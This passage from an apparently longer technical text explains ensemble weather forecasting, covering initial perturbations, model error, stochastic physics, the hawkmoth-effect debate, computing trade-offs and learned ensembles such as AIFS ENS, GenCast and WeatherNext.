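Feng and colleagues are right that no member is likely to be correct everywhere, but people mostly use ensembles to find the probability of particular events in particular places. For any single quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature in one town, the outcome should lie between the lowest and highest of 50 reliable members 96 per cent of the time, as they accept. The question about computing resources is harder to dismiss. But a 2003 study by Roulston and Smith, which they cite, is evidence against their proposal. It found that an ensemble gave much better probabilities 3 to 10 days ahead than a more detailed single forecast with similar statistical treatment.

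### Forecasting without an analysis

All these methods alter an analysis or produce several. ECMWF is now testing a learned model that does not need an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the model, AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), which its developers trained only on gridded observations, not on a reanalysis.

AI-DOP reads the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour steps. One part of the network converts the observations into an internal description of the atmosphere, a second part moves this description forward in time, and a third turns it into predictions of future observations. The internal description serves as an analysis, but it does not consist of temperatures and winds that a forecaster could inspect or alter.

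In November 2026, ECMWF was running two versions of the model every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. Forecasts are ready within minutes of the latest observations, and ECMWF sees no fundamental obstacle to producing new ones every hour or half-hour. However, the model has to cope with late, missing and faulty data, and it still uses only some of the available observations. Its starting state is also uncertain, because the observations contain errors and leave gaps. An ensemble could in principle give each member its own perturbed observations, as the Canadian method does, but breeding and singular vectors could not be applied directly because there would be no analysis to perturb.

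### When the spread is wrong

Poorly chosen starting states can give an ensemble a spread that is too small, in the wrong places or unrelated to how uncertain the day's forecast is. In the experiment by Hamill and colleagues, the accuracy of the analysis varied from day to day, but the bred and singular-vector ensembles began with roughly the same spread each time. Their spread was not a useful guide to the likely error until day 5.

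Leutbecher and Palmer found a milder form of this problem in ECMWF's forecasts from early 2006. Two days ahead, the ensemble exaggerated the difference between predictable and unpredictable situations, so errors were smaller than a large spread implied and larger than a small one implied. At five to ten days, the spread matched the errors fairly well. *Singular vector ensemble forecasting systems and the prediction of flow dependent uncertainty* (2004) uses a simple linear model to suggest that any ensemble based on only some of the singular vectors may have this fault. The remedy it describes is to correct the average spread and its variations separately.

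ECMWF's first ensemble also had too little spread over the Northern Hemisphere in summer. Errors grow fastest in winter storms, so a worldwide search for the fastest-growing patterns found most of them in the Southern Hemisphere, where it was winter. Buizza and colleagues solved this by restricting the search to chosen regions, which let ECMWF treat each hemisphere separately.

The tropics were more difficult because growth there depends on the release of heat in clouds, and the simplified model used for the search greatly exaggerated this growth. ECMWF therefore altered the tropical analysis only around tropical cyclones, using five singular vectors for each targeted region. The predicted tracks of Hurricane Katrina were widely scattered in the ensemble that started at midnight UTC on 26 August 2005. In the ensemble that started 12 hours later, the tracks were much closer together, and most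 were close to the real one.

Breeding can also put spread in the wrong place because of how the perturbations are shrunk. Hamill and colleagues shrank their bred perturbations only where they exceeded a regional limit. This left sharp kinks at the edges of those areas, which created large differences in wind where the forecast was not especially uncertain.

Making all the initial perturbations larger can correct a small spread at one stage of the forecast but leave too much at another. Palmer recalls that ECMWF's early ensemble had somewhat too little spread by day 7 outside the tropics and far too little by day 3 in the tropics. Larger singular vectors would have given the right spread at day 7, but too much in the first few days. No single size was right throughout the forecast, because every member used the same model and the ensemble made no allowance for that model's errors.

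## Allowing for errors in the model itself

Real models add a little error at every step, and chaos magnifies these errors just as it magnifies errors in the analysis. An ensemble that varies only the starting state wrongly assumes that the model would give a perfect forecast from a perfect analysis.

A simplified calculation shows what such an ensemble misses. Suppose that errors double every day, that the analysis error has a typical size of 1, and that the model adds a fresh error of typical size q each day. Every member makes the same model errors, so the members differ only because they started differently. After n days,

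variance of the members = 4ⁿ

mean squared error of the control = 4ⁿ + q²(4ⁿ − 1)/3

With q = 2, the ensemble is overconfident, because the typical error on day 3 is about 12 but the spread is only 8. The ratio of error to spread soon settles at 1.53. At that ratio, if the errors follow a bell curve, a range that holds 90 per cent of the members holds the real outcome only 72 per cent of the time.

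Larger initial perturbations cannot correct this at every lead time, so the ensemble has to represent the model's errors as they arise during the forecast.

### Where model error comes from

A global model cannot directly simulate any motion smaller than its grid boxes. That leaves out individual clouds, turbulence near the ground and the flow of air over small mountains. Each of these still affects the average wind, temperature and humidity of the box, so modellers estimate the effect with an approximate formula, called a parametrisation. For convection, the formula might use the temperature and humidity at each level to calculate whether air would rise and the resulting rate of heating and drying.

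Such a formula can have the wrong form or the wrong constants, or the model may leave out the process altogether. Palmer recalls that a new global model at the Met Office in the early 1980s had such strong westerly winds that it was useless for monthly forecasts. Air crossing mountains sets off waves that travel upwards and slow the wind where they break, and the model had no formula for waves too small for its grid. The excessive winds led Palmer and his colleagues to write one. An ensemble could not have revealed the fault, because every member would have had the same excessive winds.

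An error of this kind is systematic, so forecasters can find it by comparing many forecasts with what happened, and can remove some of it by statistical correction. Other errors change from day to day with the clouds and eddies, and these are the errors that ensembles are designed to represent.

### Why unresolved motions call for random numbers

Traditional parametrisations calculate the combined effect of eddies and clouds from average conditions, much as physics represents the combined effect of a fluid's molecules as a smooth viscosity. This works for molecules because there are so many of them. If N independent objects each contribute a variable amount, their total typically varies by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is less than a billionth for the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air but a half for four thunderstorms in a grid box. Grid boxes with the same average temperature and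 humidity can therefore have quite different amounts of heating, and a formula based only on the averages cannot determine which amount is correct on a given day.

Palmer makes a more ambitious argument from the butterfly effect. A computer model has to cut off the equations of motion at some scale. If errors from below the cut-off always reach the large scales within a fixed time, however fine the grid, then the resolved part of the atmosphere does not determine its own future. Palmer concludes that no deterministic formula for the unresolved part can be consistent, and that the formula should include random numbers.

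That conclusion depends on the butterfly effect, which is still unproved. The simpler argument from the small number of clouds does not depend on it. This argument supports only the weaker claim that a random formula describes the uncertainty better than a fixed one, but that is enough to justify using random formulas.

Adding random numbers to a model can also change its average behaviour, just as variance in x lowered the next average in the map 4x(1 − x). Palmer gives a stranger example from Lorenz's 1963 equations, where added noise makes the trajectory stay longer in each lobe. The trajectory can cross to the other lobe only from small regions of the state space, and the noise tends to push it out of them. A random scheme may therefore reduce or create bias in a model, as well as increase the spread.

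### Perturbing the tendencies

The best-known scheme perturbs tendencies, the rates at which the parametrised processes change each variable. In simplified form, the model solves

dx/dt = D(x) + (1 + μr) · P(x)

where D is the effect of the motions that the grid resolves, P is the total tendency from the parametrisations, and r is a random number that averages zero. The factor μ is normally 1 but can fade to zero at heights where perturbations cause trouble. If the formulas give a heating rate of 4 degrees a day, r = 0.5 raises it to 6 and r = −0.5 lowers it to 2.

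Each member has its own r, which varies smoothly over the map and changes gradually over time. The change must be gradual because rapid noise averages out. Suppose that r has a typical size of 0.5. If the computer drew a new value at each of 96 steps in a day, the daily average would typically be only 0.05 in size. If each value lasted six hours, there would be four draws a day and the average would typically be 0.25. ECMWF's later version summed three patterns, which typically lasted 6 hours, 3 days and 30 days and extended over about 500, 1,000 and 2,000 km respectively. It used the same r for wind, temperature and humidity, so that extra heating from condensation came with extra drying.

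ECMWF put the first version of this scheme into operation on 21 October 1998, according to Buizza, Miller and Palmer (1999), *Stochastic representation of model uncertainties in the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*. Palmer's later article gives 1999, the year the paper came out. That version multiplied the tendencies by random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5, which increased the ensemble's spread and improved the probability forecasts of weather such as rain.

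An obvious weakness of the scheme is that the perturbation is proportional to P. If the convection formula wrongly predicts that no storm will form, P contains no convective heating and no value of r can add it. If strong heating by clouds balances strong cooling by radiation, P is close to zero, so the scheme adds almost no perturbation even though the situation is very uncertain.

### Perturbing the parameters and combining models

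Another approach is to vary numbers in the model's formulas, such as the rate at which a rising cloud mixes with the drier air around it. Observations only narrow these numbers to a plausible range, so each member can use a different value or let the value drift during the forecast. This applies the uncertainty where specialists think it arises, and it can change whether a storm forms. In November 2024 ECMWF replaced its perturbed tendencies with a scheme of this kind, which varies more than twenty quantities. Varying the numbers can't correct a formula that has the wrong form.

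Combining models from different centres accounts for more of the model error, because their formulas differ in form. Suppose one ensemble predicts a temperature of 10 degrees and another 14, each with a spread of 1 degree. Pooling them in equal shares gives a mean of 12 degrees and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, or a spread of about 2.2 degrees. Most of that variance comes from the disagreement between the models, which neither ensemble could have shown alone.

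Hurricane Sandy in 2012 shows why this disagreement can matter. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018) recounts that, seven to ten days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble accurately predicted that the storm would strike the New York area, while the American ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. The paper attributes the difference to the models. But the centres also used different analyses, so the case does not isolate model error. Even so, a user with both ensembles would have had a warning that a user with only the American one lacked.

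More models do not automatically give better forecasts. Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, found that pooling nine centres' ensembles did not improve on ECMWF's alone for temperature, but pooling the best four did. Once they had used past forecasts to correct the bias and spread of ECMWF's ensemble, it did as well as the four-centre pool or better. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) found that a combination can beat its best member, but only if the separate ensembles are overconfident. Models also share errors, since modellers borrow one another's formulas and use similar grids, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent models would be.

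Weisheimer, Palmer and Doblas-Reyes (2011) compared all three remedies in *Assessment of representations of model uncertainty in monthly and seasonal forecast ensembles*. For the first month, the ensemble with random physics gave the best probabilities overall. For the first season, the combination of models was best for temperature over most land areas, and random physics was most often best for rainfall. Each remedy represents only some of the ways a model can be wrong, so one is unlikely to always be best, and none of them covers a process that every modeller has left out.

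### Two apprentices and a fish pond

All these remedies rely on the assumption that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct probabilities. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that this assumption fails in a nonlinear system when the model has structural error, meaning that its equations have the wrong form and no choice of constants would make them right.

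"Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices" describes a demon who knows the exact state of the world and its exact laws, and who can compute anything. The demon has two apprentices with the same computing power, and both run ensembles. The Senior Apprentice knows the laws but can measure the starting state only approximately. The Freshman works from the same imprecise measurements, but with slightly wrong laws.

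Their task is to predict the number of fish in a pond, as a share x of the most it can hold. The Freshman believes that each week's share follows from the last by the map already used for error growth, F(x) = 4x(1 − x). The true rule is

T(x) = (1 − ε) · 4x(1 − x) + ε · (16/5) · x(1 − 2x² + x³)

with ε = 0.1. This looks complicated, but x(1 − 2x² + x³) equals x(1 − x)(1 + x − x²), and the whole expression reduces to

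T = F − 0.02 · F(1 − F)

The true rule gives a slightly lower value than the Freshman's. The difference is greatest when F is one half, where it is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, so the Freshman's one-week forecasts would never be wrong by more than half a percentage point.

The table follows both rules from exactly the same starting value, so the whole difference comes from the model.

| Week | Freshman's rule | True rule | Difference |
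|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 | 0.304 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.905 | 0.739 |

Frigg and colleagues ran ensembles of 1,024 starting values under each rule and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal bins. In their main example, the two ensembles overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. The Senior Apprentice's ensemble still covered the true outcome, but the Freshman's gave high probabilities to outcomes that did not occur and almost no probability to the one that did.

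They repeated this with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At week 8, the Freshman's probabilities were roughly right in about a quarter of cases and about as wrong as in the main example in almost half.

Because four-week forecasts looked safe, Frigg and colleagues had the Freshman open a casino based on them. It pays 1/p pounds for each pound staked on a winning bin to which the model gives probability p. If the bin's true probability is q, the gambler receives q/p pounds on average. For example, if the model gives a bin 1 per cent and the true probability is 10 per cent, the average return is £10 for every £1 staked. Nine gamblers each started with £1,000 and bet a tenth of their money every round. They had no inside knowledge, and each bet on every bin whose stated probability fell within a certain range. After 2,500 rounds, seven had multiplied their money at least tenfold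 and two had lost everything. In repeat runs, the casino started with £1 million each time. It usually failed within a few rounds and never lasted beyond 40.

The Freshman's best defence was to stop offering long odds. With a minimum p of 0.05, so that no bet paid more than 20 times the stake, only two gamblers still won, and with a minimum of 0.2 none did. The values of p for an event and its opposite can then add up to more than 1, so they are no longer probabilities. Frigg and colleagues think anyone using an imperfect model should accept this.

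### How much the example depends on its details

The Freshman could allow for structural error by adding a random number between −0.005 and 0.005 to every ensemble member each week. Frigg and colleagues say that probabilities cope with uncertain starting states but that "we have no comparable move" against structural error. In this example, however, the true value always lies within 0.005 of the Freshman's one-week forecast, so the ensemble could follow the true path and the Freshman would no longer rule it out. The probabilities would still be imperfect, because the real correction is always downward. Perturbed tendencies are based on the same idea. To use it, the Freshman would need a record of past forecasts showing roughly how large the one-week error is.

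The result also depends on how precisely the apprentices measure the pond. A starting error and a new model error both double each week on average, so their ratio stays roughly constant. If the starting uncertainty is much smaller than 0.005, the two ensembles separate while each is still narrow. If it is much larger, they spread over the same range before the model error matters. The problem is therefore worst when observations are much better than the model. In weather forecasting, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart, as Vonich and Hakim found with GraphCast. An ensemble is more likely to have too little spread than to miss the truth entirely.

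### The argument from structural stability

Frigg and colleagues use the mathematics of structural stability to show that the pond is not a special case. Roughly speaking, a system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its trajectories, so that the old pattern could be stretched continuously into the new one. For flows on two-dimensional surfaces, almost any system is either stable or very close to one that is. In 1966 Stephen Smale showed that this is not true in general, because some systems have no stable system close to them.

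Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume instability unless they can show otherwise. They call the resulting loss of useful forecasts the "hawkmoth effect", a name Erica Thompson had coined by analogy with the butterfly effect. They describe the argument as plausible but not proved.

Nabergall and colleagues reply that a system without structural stability only lacks a guarantee that nearby models will forecast it well. A system fails the definition if a single nearby model behaves differently, even if every other nearby model gives excellent forecasts. The definition also doesn't measure how large the errors become or how fast they grow. Their counterexample is the solar system, which they regard as structurally unstable and which astronomers predict very well. Smale's result also doesn't show that most systems are unstable. It concerns which systems lie close to which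 others, and a set can come arbitrarily close to everything while having zero size, as the fractions do among the real numbers.

These objections succeed. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, defends the more modest claim that a change in the overall pattern of trajectories can matter for a forecast even if we have no formula for how much. That is true, but Lam accepts that it is extremely difficult to say how often this happens in a real climate model, or over what period.

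Nabergall and colleagues also dispute the example itself. The definition of structural stability that Frigg and colleagues rely on applies only to rules that can be run backwards, and this map cannot be, because 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. Moreover, the Freshman's rule and the true rule are equivalent in the sense that structural stability demands. Both stretch each half of the range over the whole range, so any record of whether x was above or below one half each week fits one starting value under the Freshman's rule and a slightly different one under the true rule. Pairing these values turns every trajectory of one rule into a trajectory of the other. For instance, the value that repeats forever is 0.75 under one rule and about 0.749 under the other. The Freshman's forecasts fail despite this equivalence, so structural instability cannot be the reason.

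The next objection is weaker. Nabergall and colleagues say that a small one-week error is too easy a test of whether two models are close, since two rules can pass it and still have very different slopes. They add that Frigg and colleagues chose one "highly atypical" alteration from infinitely many. Their warning about the test is fair in general. In a related paper, Frigg and colleagues printed a slightly different formula and again gave its greatest error as 0.005, when it was really 0.04. But the two rules in the pond are close by stricter standards too. The slope of T is the slope of F multiplied by 0.98 + 0.04F, so the slopes never differ by more than 2 per cent.

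It is also not unusual for the forecasts to separate this quickly. Almost any lasting change to a chaotic rule adds a small new error at each step, and an error of 0.005 that doubles every week fills the whole range in about eight weeks. Ordinary sensitive dependence explains the failure. Frigg and colleagues were right that a small structural error can ruin an ensemble's probabilities, but wrong about the general reason.

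### Some nearby model or most of them

Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, reaches a similar view of the mathematics with a different argument. In ordinary chaotic mixing, starting states from any small region eventually reach every other region. Mayo-Wilson defines "structural mixing" by holding the starting state fixed and varying the model. A set of models has this property around a given model if, for any starting state, target region and degree of closeness, there is a time after which, at every moment, at least one model that close to the given one puts the system in the target region.

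Mayo-Wilson then proves that if a model is continuous and chaotic, in the sense that it mixes in the ordinary way, the set of all possible models is structurally mixing around it. The proof relies on changing the model at a single state. Suppose the pond's rule is exactly 4x(1 − x), except that 0.3 leads to 0.840001 instead of 0.84. A trajectory that passes through 0.3 then acquires an error of a millionth, and about twenty steps later it could be anywhere. A suitable choice of error can steer the trajectory into any region.

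The theorem still holds if scientists consider only models that their data cannot distinguish from the true one, because the altered state may be one nobody has observed. Mayo-Wilson therefore connects structural chaos to the problem of induction, which is that any finite record of the past fits many laws that lead to different futures.

This result supports the hawkmoth argument less than it may seem to. It shows that for any given outcome there is a nearby model that leads to it, but not that most nearby models do, and it sets no limit on how long the models take to diverge. The models in the proof jump abruptly at one point, and Mayo-Wilson does not claim that physical laws do the same. Mayo-Wilson also doubts that structural instability is the right counterpart of chaos, since its definitions contain no probabilities and usually concern a single time step rather than the distant future.

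Goodwin and Winsberg, in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the case against climate models as an argument by analogy with the pond and question how far the analogy reaches. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply to four publications by Winsberg and various co-authors and maintain that all the criticisms fail. They argue that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to give probabilities that people can act on. This is narrower than the 2014 claim that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's probabilities. It also leaves open whether any particular weather or climate model is structurally unstable, a question that Nabergall and colleagues press.

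The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error often ruins a forecast sooner than chaos in the real system would. They even call it the dominant source of error growth in weather forecasts, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on separating the two kinds of error supports. They mainly conclude that only evidence about each kind of forecast can show how serious model error is.

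### Forecasts that can be checked and forecasts that cannot

For daily weather, the evidence is against the strong form of the hawkmoth argument. Weather models have structural errors, but by 2017 repeated correction had given ECMWF's ensemble a realistic spread. Forecasters learn within days how wrong they were and can adjust the random perturbations until the spread is about right. In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) likewise distinguish "weather-like" tasks, which offer many chances to compare a model with real outcomes.

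However good the model is, the share of members that predict an event can be trusted as its probability only when a record of similar forecasts supports it. For a storm worse than any in the record, there are few similar forecasts, and a process missing from the model could make all the members wrong together. The Freshman's refusal to offer very long odds is sensible in that situation.

The argument is strongest against detailed forecasts that nobody can check in time. Frigg and colleagues point to UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that offered daily weather series on a 5 km grid and probabilities for the hottest day in central London in 2080. Forecasts that far ahead have no record of past outcomes from which to estimate how large the random perturbations should be. According to a study that Lam cites, uncertainty about the model also tends to outweigh natural variability in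 long-range projections of ten-year average temperatures.

However, a climate projection concerns the long-run distribution of weather rather than the location of a particular storm, and the pond results are more encouraging for projections of this kind. At weeks 16 and 32, the apprentices' ensembles were similar again, because both were approaching much the same long-run distribution. Frigg and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this for other systems, and that a changing climate has no fixed distribution to approach. Nabergall and colleagues answer that small changes to real climate models usually have little effect on their long-run statistics.

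*Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (Stainforth et al., 2005) varied the parameters of one climate model within plausible ranges. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from less than 2 degrees to more than 11. *Using numerical weather prediction to assess climate models* (Rodwell and Palmer, 2007) later tested some of these versions by starting short weather forecasts from analyses of the real atmosphere and examining how the model drifted during the first few hours. Versions that warmed extremely because of unusually weak mixing between clouds and the surrounding air drifted unrealistically, which was a reason to reject them or give them less weight.

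Daily checks can therefore help evaluate forecasts for the distant future if the same fast processes control both. They cannot test slow processes, such as the melting of ice sheets, or processes that begin only in a climate warmer than today's. For those, a range of outcomes supported by physical reasoning is easier to defend than a precise probability based on the share of model runs that produce a given outcome.

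## Running the ensemble: size, resolution and choice of model

A weather service has limited computing time before its forecast is due, and must divide it between the number of members, the fineness of the grid, the length of the forecast and the number of new ensembles each day. Learned models need so little computing per member that Google DeepMind now runs 1,000 members at once for tropical cyclones. However, most of these models have coarser grids than the best physics-based ensemble, and they still depend on physics-based systems for training data and usually for their starting states.

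### What a finer grid costs

If modellers halve the width of the grid boxes, they need four times as many boxes to cover the globe. They usually have to halve the time step as well, because air and waves cross a narrower box sooner. The forecast then costs about eight times as much, or sixteen times if they also double the number of levels. For N members, a forecast length T, f starts a day and a grid spacing Δ, the rule is

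daily cost ∝ N · T · f / Δ³

Actual computing time differs somewhat from the rule, because processors also spend time exchanging and storing data. The table uses the rule to estimate how many forecasts a centre could run in the computing time that ECMWF's present 51 take.

| Grid spacing | Forecasts for the same cost |
|---|---|
| 36 km | 3,264 |
| 18 km | 408 |
| 9 km | 51 |
| 4.5 km | 6 |

Adding members beyond about 50 hardly improves the ensemble mean. By Leith's formula, going from 51 members to 408 lowers the expected squared error of the mean by only 1.7 per cent. Extra members are more useful for estimating the probability of rare events, which a small ensemble can easily miss.

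A finer grid reduces model error because the model can represent more of the mountains, coasts and storms directly. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that a 4.4 km version of ECMWF's model scores better than the 9 km version. By the cube rule, each 4.4 km forecast takes about 8.6 times as much computation. The extra detail loses its predictive value within about three days, when errors in motions smaller than 200 km saturate. After that, a fine grid can still produce showers of realistic strength, but not in the right places.

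Refining one part of the system can also cause problems elsewhere. In November 2024 ECMWF began computing its perturbed analyses on a finer grid, which deepened the tropical cyclones in them. ECMWF then shifts these analyses so that they centre on the main one. According to *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026), this step sometimes turned the deeper cyclones into unrealistic starting states. The next version, introduced in May 2026, treats large and small scales differently in this step.

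The November 2024 upgrade improved ECMWF's upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011. The gains came from finer perturbed analyses, better use of temperature measurements near the ground and a new scheme for varying the model's parameters, not from extra members.

Updating forecasts more often uses computing time that could go towards larger ensembles or finer resolution. If errors double every day and a half, a forecast that starts six hours later has errors about 11 per cent smaller at any given moment, provided its analysis is equally accurate. Running twice as many ensembles takes twice the computing time unless some of them cover a shorter period.

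### Current configurations

ECMWF divides its computing differently for different lead times (ECMWF, 2025). The table compares its physics-based ensembles with two learned ones, ECMWF's AIFS ENS and Google's WeatherNext 3. The details of the learned ensembles come from ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* and Google's documentation.

| Ensemble | Forecasts per run | Grid spacing | Length | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
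| ECMWF medium-range | 51 | 9 km | 15 days, or 6 days for two of the runs | 4 a day |
| ECMWF sub-seasonal | 100 | 36 km | 46 days | 1 a day |
| ECMWF seasonal | 51 | 36 km | 7 months | 1 a month |
| AIFS ENS | 51 | 31 km | 15 days | 4 a day |
| WeatherNext 3 | 64 | About 10 km at the surface, 25 km higher up | 15 days, or 48 hours for the runs between the main ones | 24 a day |

Stopping two of the four medium-range runs at six days saves 30 per cent of the computing that four full runs would need. The sub-seasonal ensemble has twice as many members and runs three times as far ahead, but its grid is coarser, so by the cube rule each run needs about a tenth of the computing of a full medium-range run.

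More members and less detail make sense at that range because the predictable signal is small. Suppose, for example, that the ocean shifts a region's expected temperature in week four by half a degree, while the members have a standard deviation of about 4 degrees. The average of 50 members has a sampling error of 4/√50, or 0.57 degrees, which is larger than the shift. The error falls to 0.4 degrees with 100 members and to 0.13 degrees with 1,000.

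### How a learned model produces different members

A model trained to minimise squared error gives one smooth forecast from each starting state. Altering the starting state produces more forecasts, but they are all too smooth, so they usually differ too little. Newer models include random numbers in the forecast itself.

GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, is a diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to real weather states and trained a network to recover the originals, given the two preceding states. To make a forecast, GenCast starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some noise each time, until it has a plausible state for 12 hours ahead. It then uses this state to produce the next one. Repeating the forecast with different random noise gives another ensemble member.

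The network learns by minimising squared error, which normally produces a blur, but repeating the process avoids this. Suppose that the true value x is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that the network receives y, which is x plus noise with a standard deviation of s. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

tanh(y/s²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With heavy noise (s = 2), a y of 0.4 gives an estimate of 0.10, close to the average of the two outcomes. With light noise (s = 0.5), the same y gives 0.92. The early passes therefore produce something blurred, and the later ones settle on a single outcome, which depends on the random numbers.

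AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 2, Google's model of 2025, need only one pass of the network for each time step. They feed random numbers into the network along with the weather. Squared error would teach such a network to ignore the random numbers, so the developers train it on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole probability forecast. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that training AIFS ENS takes two members at a time. For a single quantity with outcome y and members x₁ and x₂, a simplified form of the score is

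(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2

Lower is better, so the network's score improves when the members are close to the outcome and also when they differ from each other. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 0 or 10 degrees, with equal chances. If both members always predict 5, the score is always 5. If each member independently picks 0 or 10 at random, both are right a quarter of the time and score 0, and both are wrong a quarter of the time and score 10. They disagree the other half of the time and also score 0, so the average is 2.5. Squared error reverses the ranking, because always predicting 5 averages 25 and picking at random averages 50.

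In this training, developers often apply the score to each variable and place separately, which, as Beucler and colleagues point out, does not guarantee realistic combinations. The forecasts for two neighbouring towns could each have the right range of temperatures, while a single member had frost in one town and summer heat in the other. FourCastNet 3's developers therefore also score the patterns in the forecast at every scale the model resolves, and ECMWF introduced a score covering several scales in the second version of AIFS ENS, in May 2026.

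AIFS ENS also starts its members from the perturbed states that ECMWF makes for its physics-based ensemble. Together, these perturbations and the random numbers give it a wide spread, even though learned models lack a realistic butterfly effect.

### Running time and cost

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip. At a minute each, 1,000 members would take one chip almost 17 hours. But the members are independent, so 100 chips could finish them in about ten minutes.

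Diffusion models are slower because they need many passes through the network for each step. A 15-day AIFS ENS forecast takes 60 six-hour steps of one pass each. A diffusion model that needed 20 passes for each of its 30 twelve-hour steps would take 600 passes. Google reports that WeatherNext 2 is eight times faster than GenCast, which is a diffusion model.

Chen and colleagues cite estimates that trained models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based ones. Much of the difference comes from using fewer grid points and time steps. AIFS ENS has 14 levels on a 31 km grid, whereas ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 137 levels on a 9 km grid, or about 116 times as many points. A physics-based model with ten-minute steps would also need 2,160 steps to reach day 15, compared with 60 six-hour steps for AIFS ENS. Together these differences account for a factor of about 4,200,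 although each step of the trained model involves much more arithmetic per point.

A physics-based model could also save computing by using a coarser grid. By the cube rule, it would need about one-fortieth of the computing on a 31 km grid that it needs on a 9 km grid. But AIFS ENS is more accurate than the 9 km physics-based ensemble for many variables, so a 31 km version would not be an equal substitute for AIFS ENS.

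These speeds leave out training, which does not add very much computing. The second version of AIFS ENS took about a week to train on 32 GPUs. The bigger omission is the analysis, which ECMWF's physics-based system must produce before AIFS ENS can start a forecast. AIFS ENS was also trained on decades of earlier analyses. A centre that runs only the learned model relies on another centre to do this work.

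### Skill in everyday forecasts

GenCast provided the first strong evidence that a learned ensemble could outperform the best physics-based one. According to Google, it beat ECMWF's ensemble on more than 96 per cent of the targets tested, where a target is, for example, temperature at a given height and lead time. The tests used weather from 2019, when ECMWF's ensemble still had an 18 km grid and so was less accurate than it is today.

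ECMWF has since compared two ensembles in daily operation: its 9 km physics-based ensemble and AIFS ENS, which became operational on 1 July 2025. Because ECMWF develops both, it is a more neutral judge than a company assessing its own product. Lang and Magnusson found that AIFS ENS improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25 per cent for winds, temperatures and pressures above the surface. When both were checked against weather-station measurements, AIFS ENS was better for temperature at all lead times and for daily rainfall during the first half of the forecast. The physics-based ensemble was better for wind near the ground and for temperature at a height of about 16 km.

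The result also depended on what ECMWF compared the forecasts with. Early in the forecast, AIFS ENS could score worse than the physics-based ensemble against ECMWF's own analysis, but not against measurements from balloons and weather stations. The analysis may share some of the physics-based model's errors, which would make that model seem more accurate than it is.

In their review of 2025, Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's two learned systems, AIFS ENS and the single-forecast AIFS, typically reduced medium-range errors by 5 to 15 per cent. For rainfall the reduction was about 10 per cent, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. ECMWF's member states, whose assessment is included in the review, found AIFS better for near-surface wind, especially over Europe and over flat terrain. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier result, since the advantage could vary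 with the region, the version and whether one scores a single forecast or an ensemble.

Google announced WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. It starts from ECMWF's analysis and the latest satellite images, so it can produce a new forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026) trained it partly on weather station measurements, so it can predict temperature and humidity at any location. At stations left out of the training, its errors were significantly smaller than those of other global models.

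Google also reports that WeatherNext 3 reduces errors in rainfall probabilities by up to 50 per cent compared with physics-based forecasts. Those errors are measured against IMERG, a satellite-based rainfall dataset. WeatherNext 3 was trained on IMERG and could have learned its errors, so the comparison probably exaggerates its advantage over models that were not. The paper also reports improvements when the forecasts are checked against other rainfall records. Google says that Brightband, a company that runs independent live comparisons, ranks WeatherNext 3 as the most accurate global model.

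### Tropical cyclones

Large-scale winds steer a tropical cyclone, and a coarse model can predict those winds well. The cyclone's strength depends much more on a compact core, which a grid of 25 to 30 km cannot resolve. Learned models were therefore good at predicting tracks before they were good at predicting intensity. GenCast's track forecasts were as accurate as those ECMWF's ensemble issued 6 to 12 hours later. In 2025, ECMWF's learned models also placed cyclones much more accurately than its physics-based ones, but made the storms too weak.

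Training contributes to this weakness, as does the coarse grid. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of a learned model that were trained differently. Training over several forecast steps improved the tracks but made the cyclones far too weak. A version without this stage kept most of the improvement in track, and beyond 36 hours it predicted intensity better than the physics-based model.

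Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, left the weather model unchanged and trained a second model to correct its intensity forecasts. The correction uses the predicted track and intensity, along with the surrounding wind, temperature and humidity. They trained it on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those from 2025. The table shows the errors in maximum wind speed, in knots (1 knot is about 1.85 km/h).

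| | AIFS | AIFS with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | almost −29 | about −2 |
| Typical error during rapid intensification | around 70 | about 23 |

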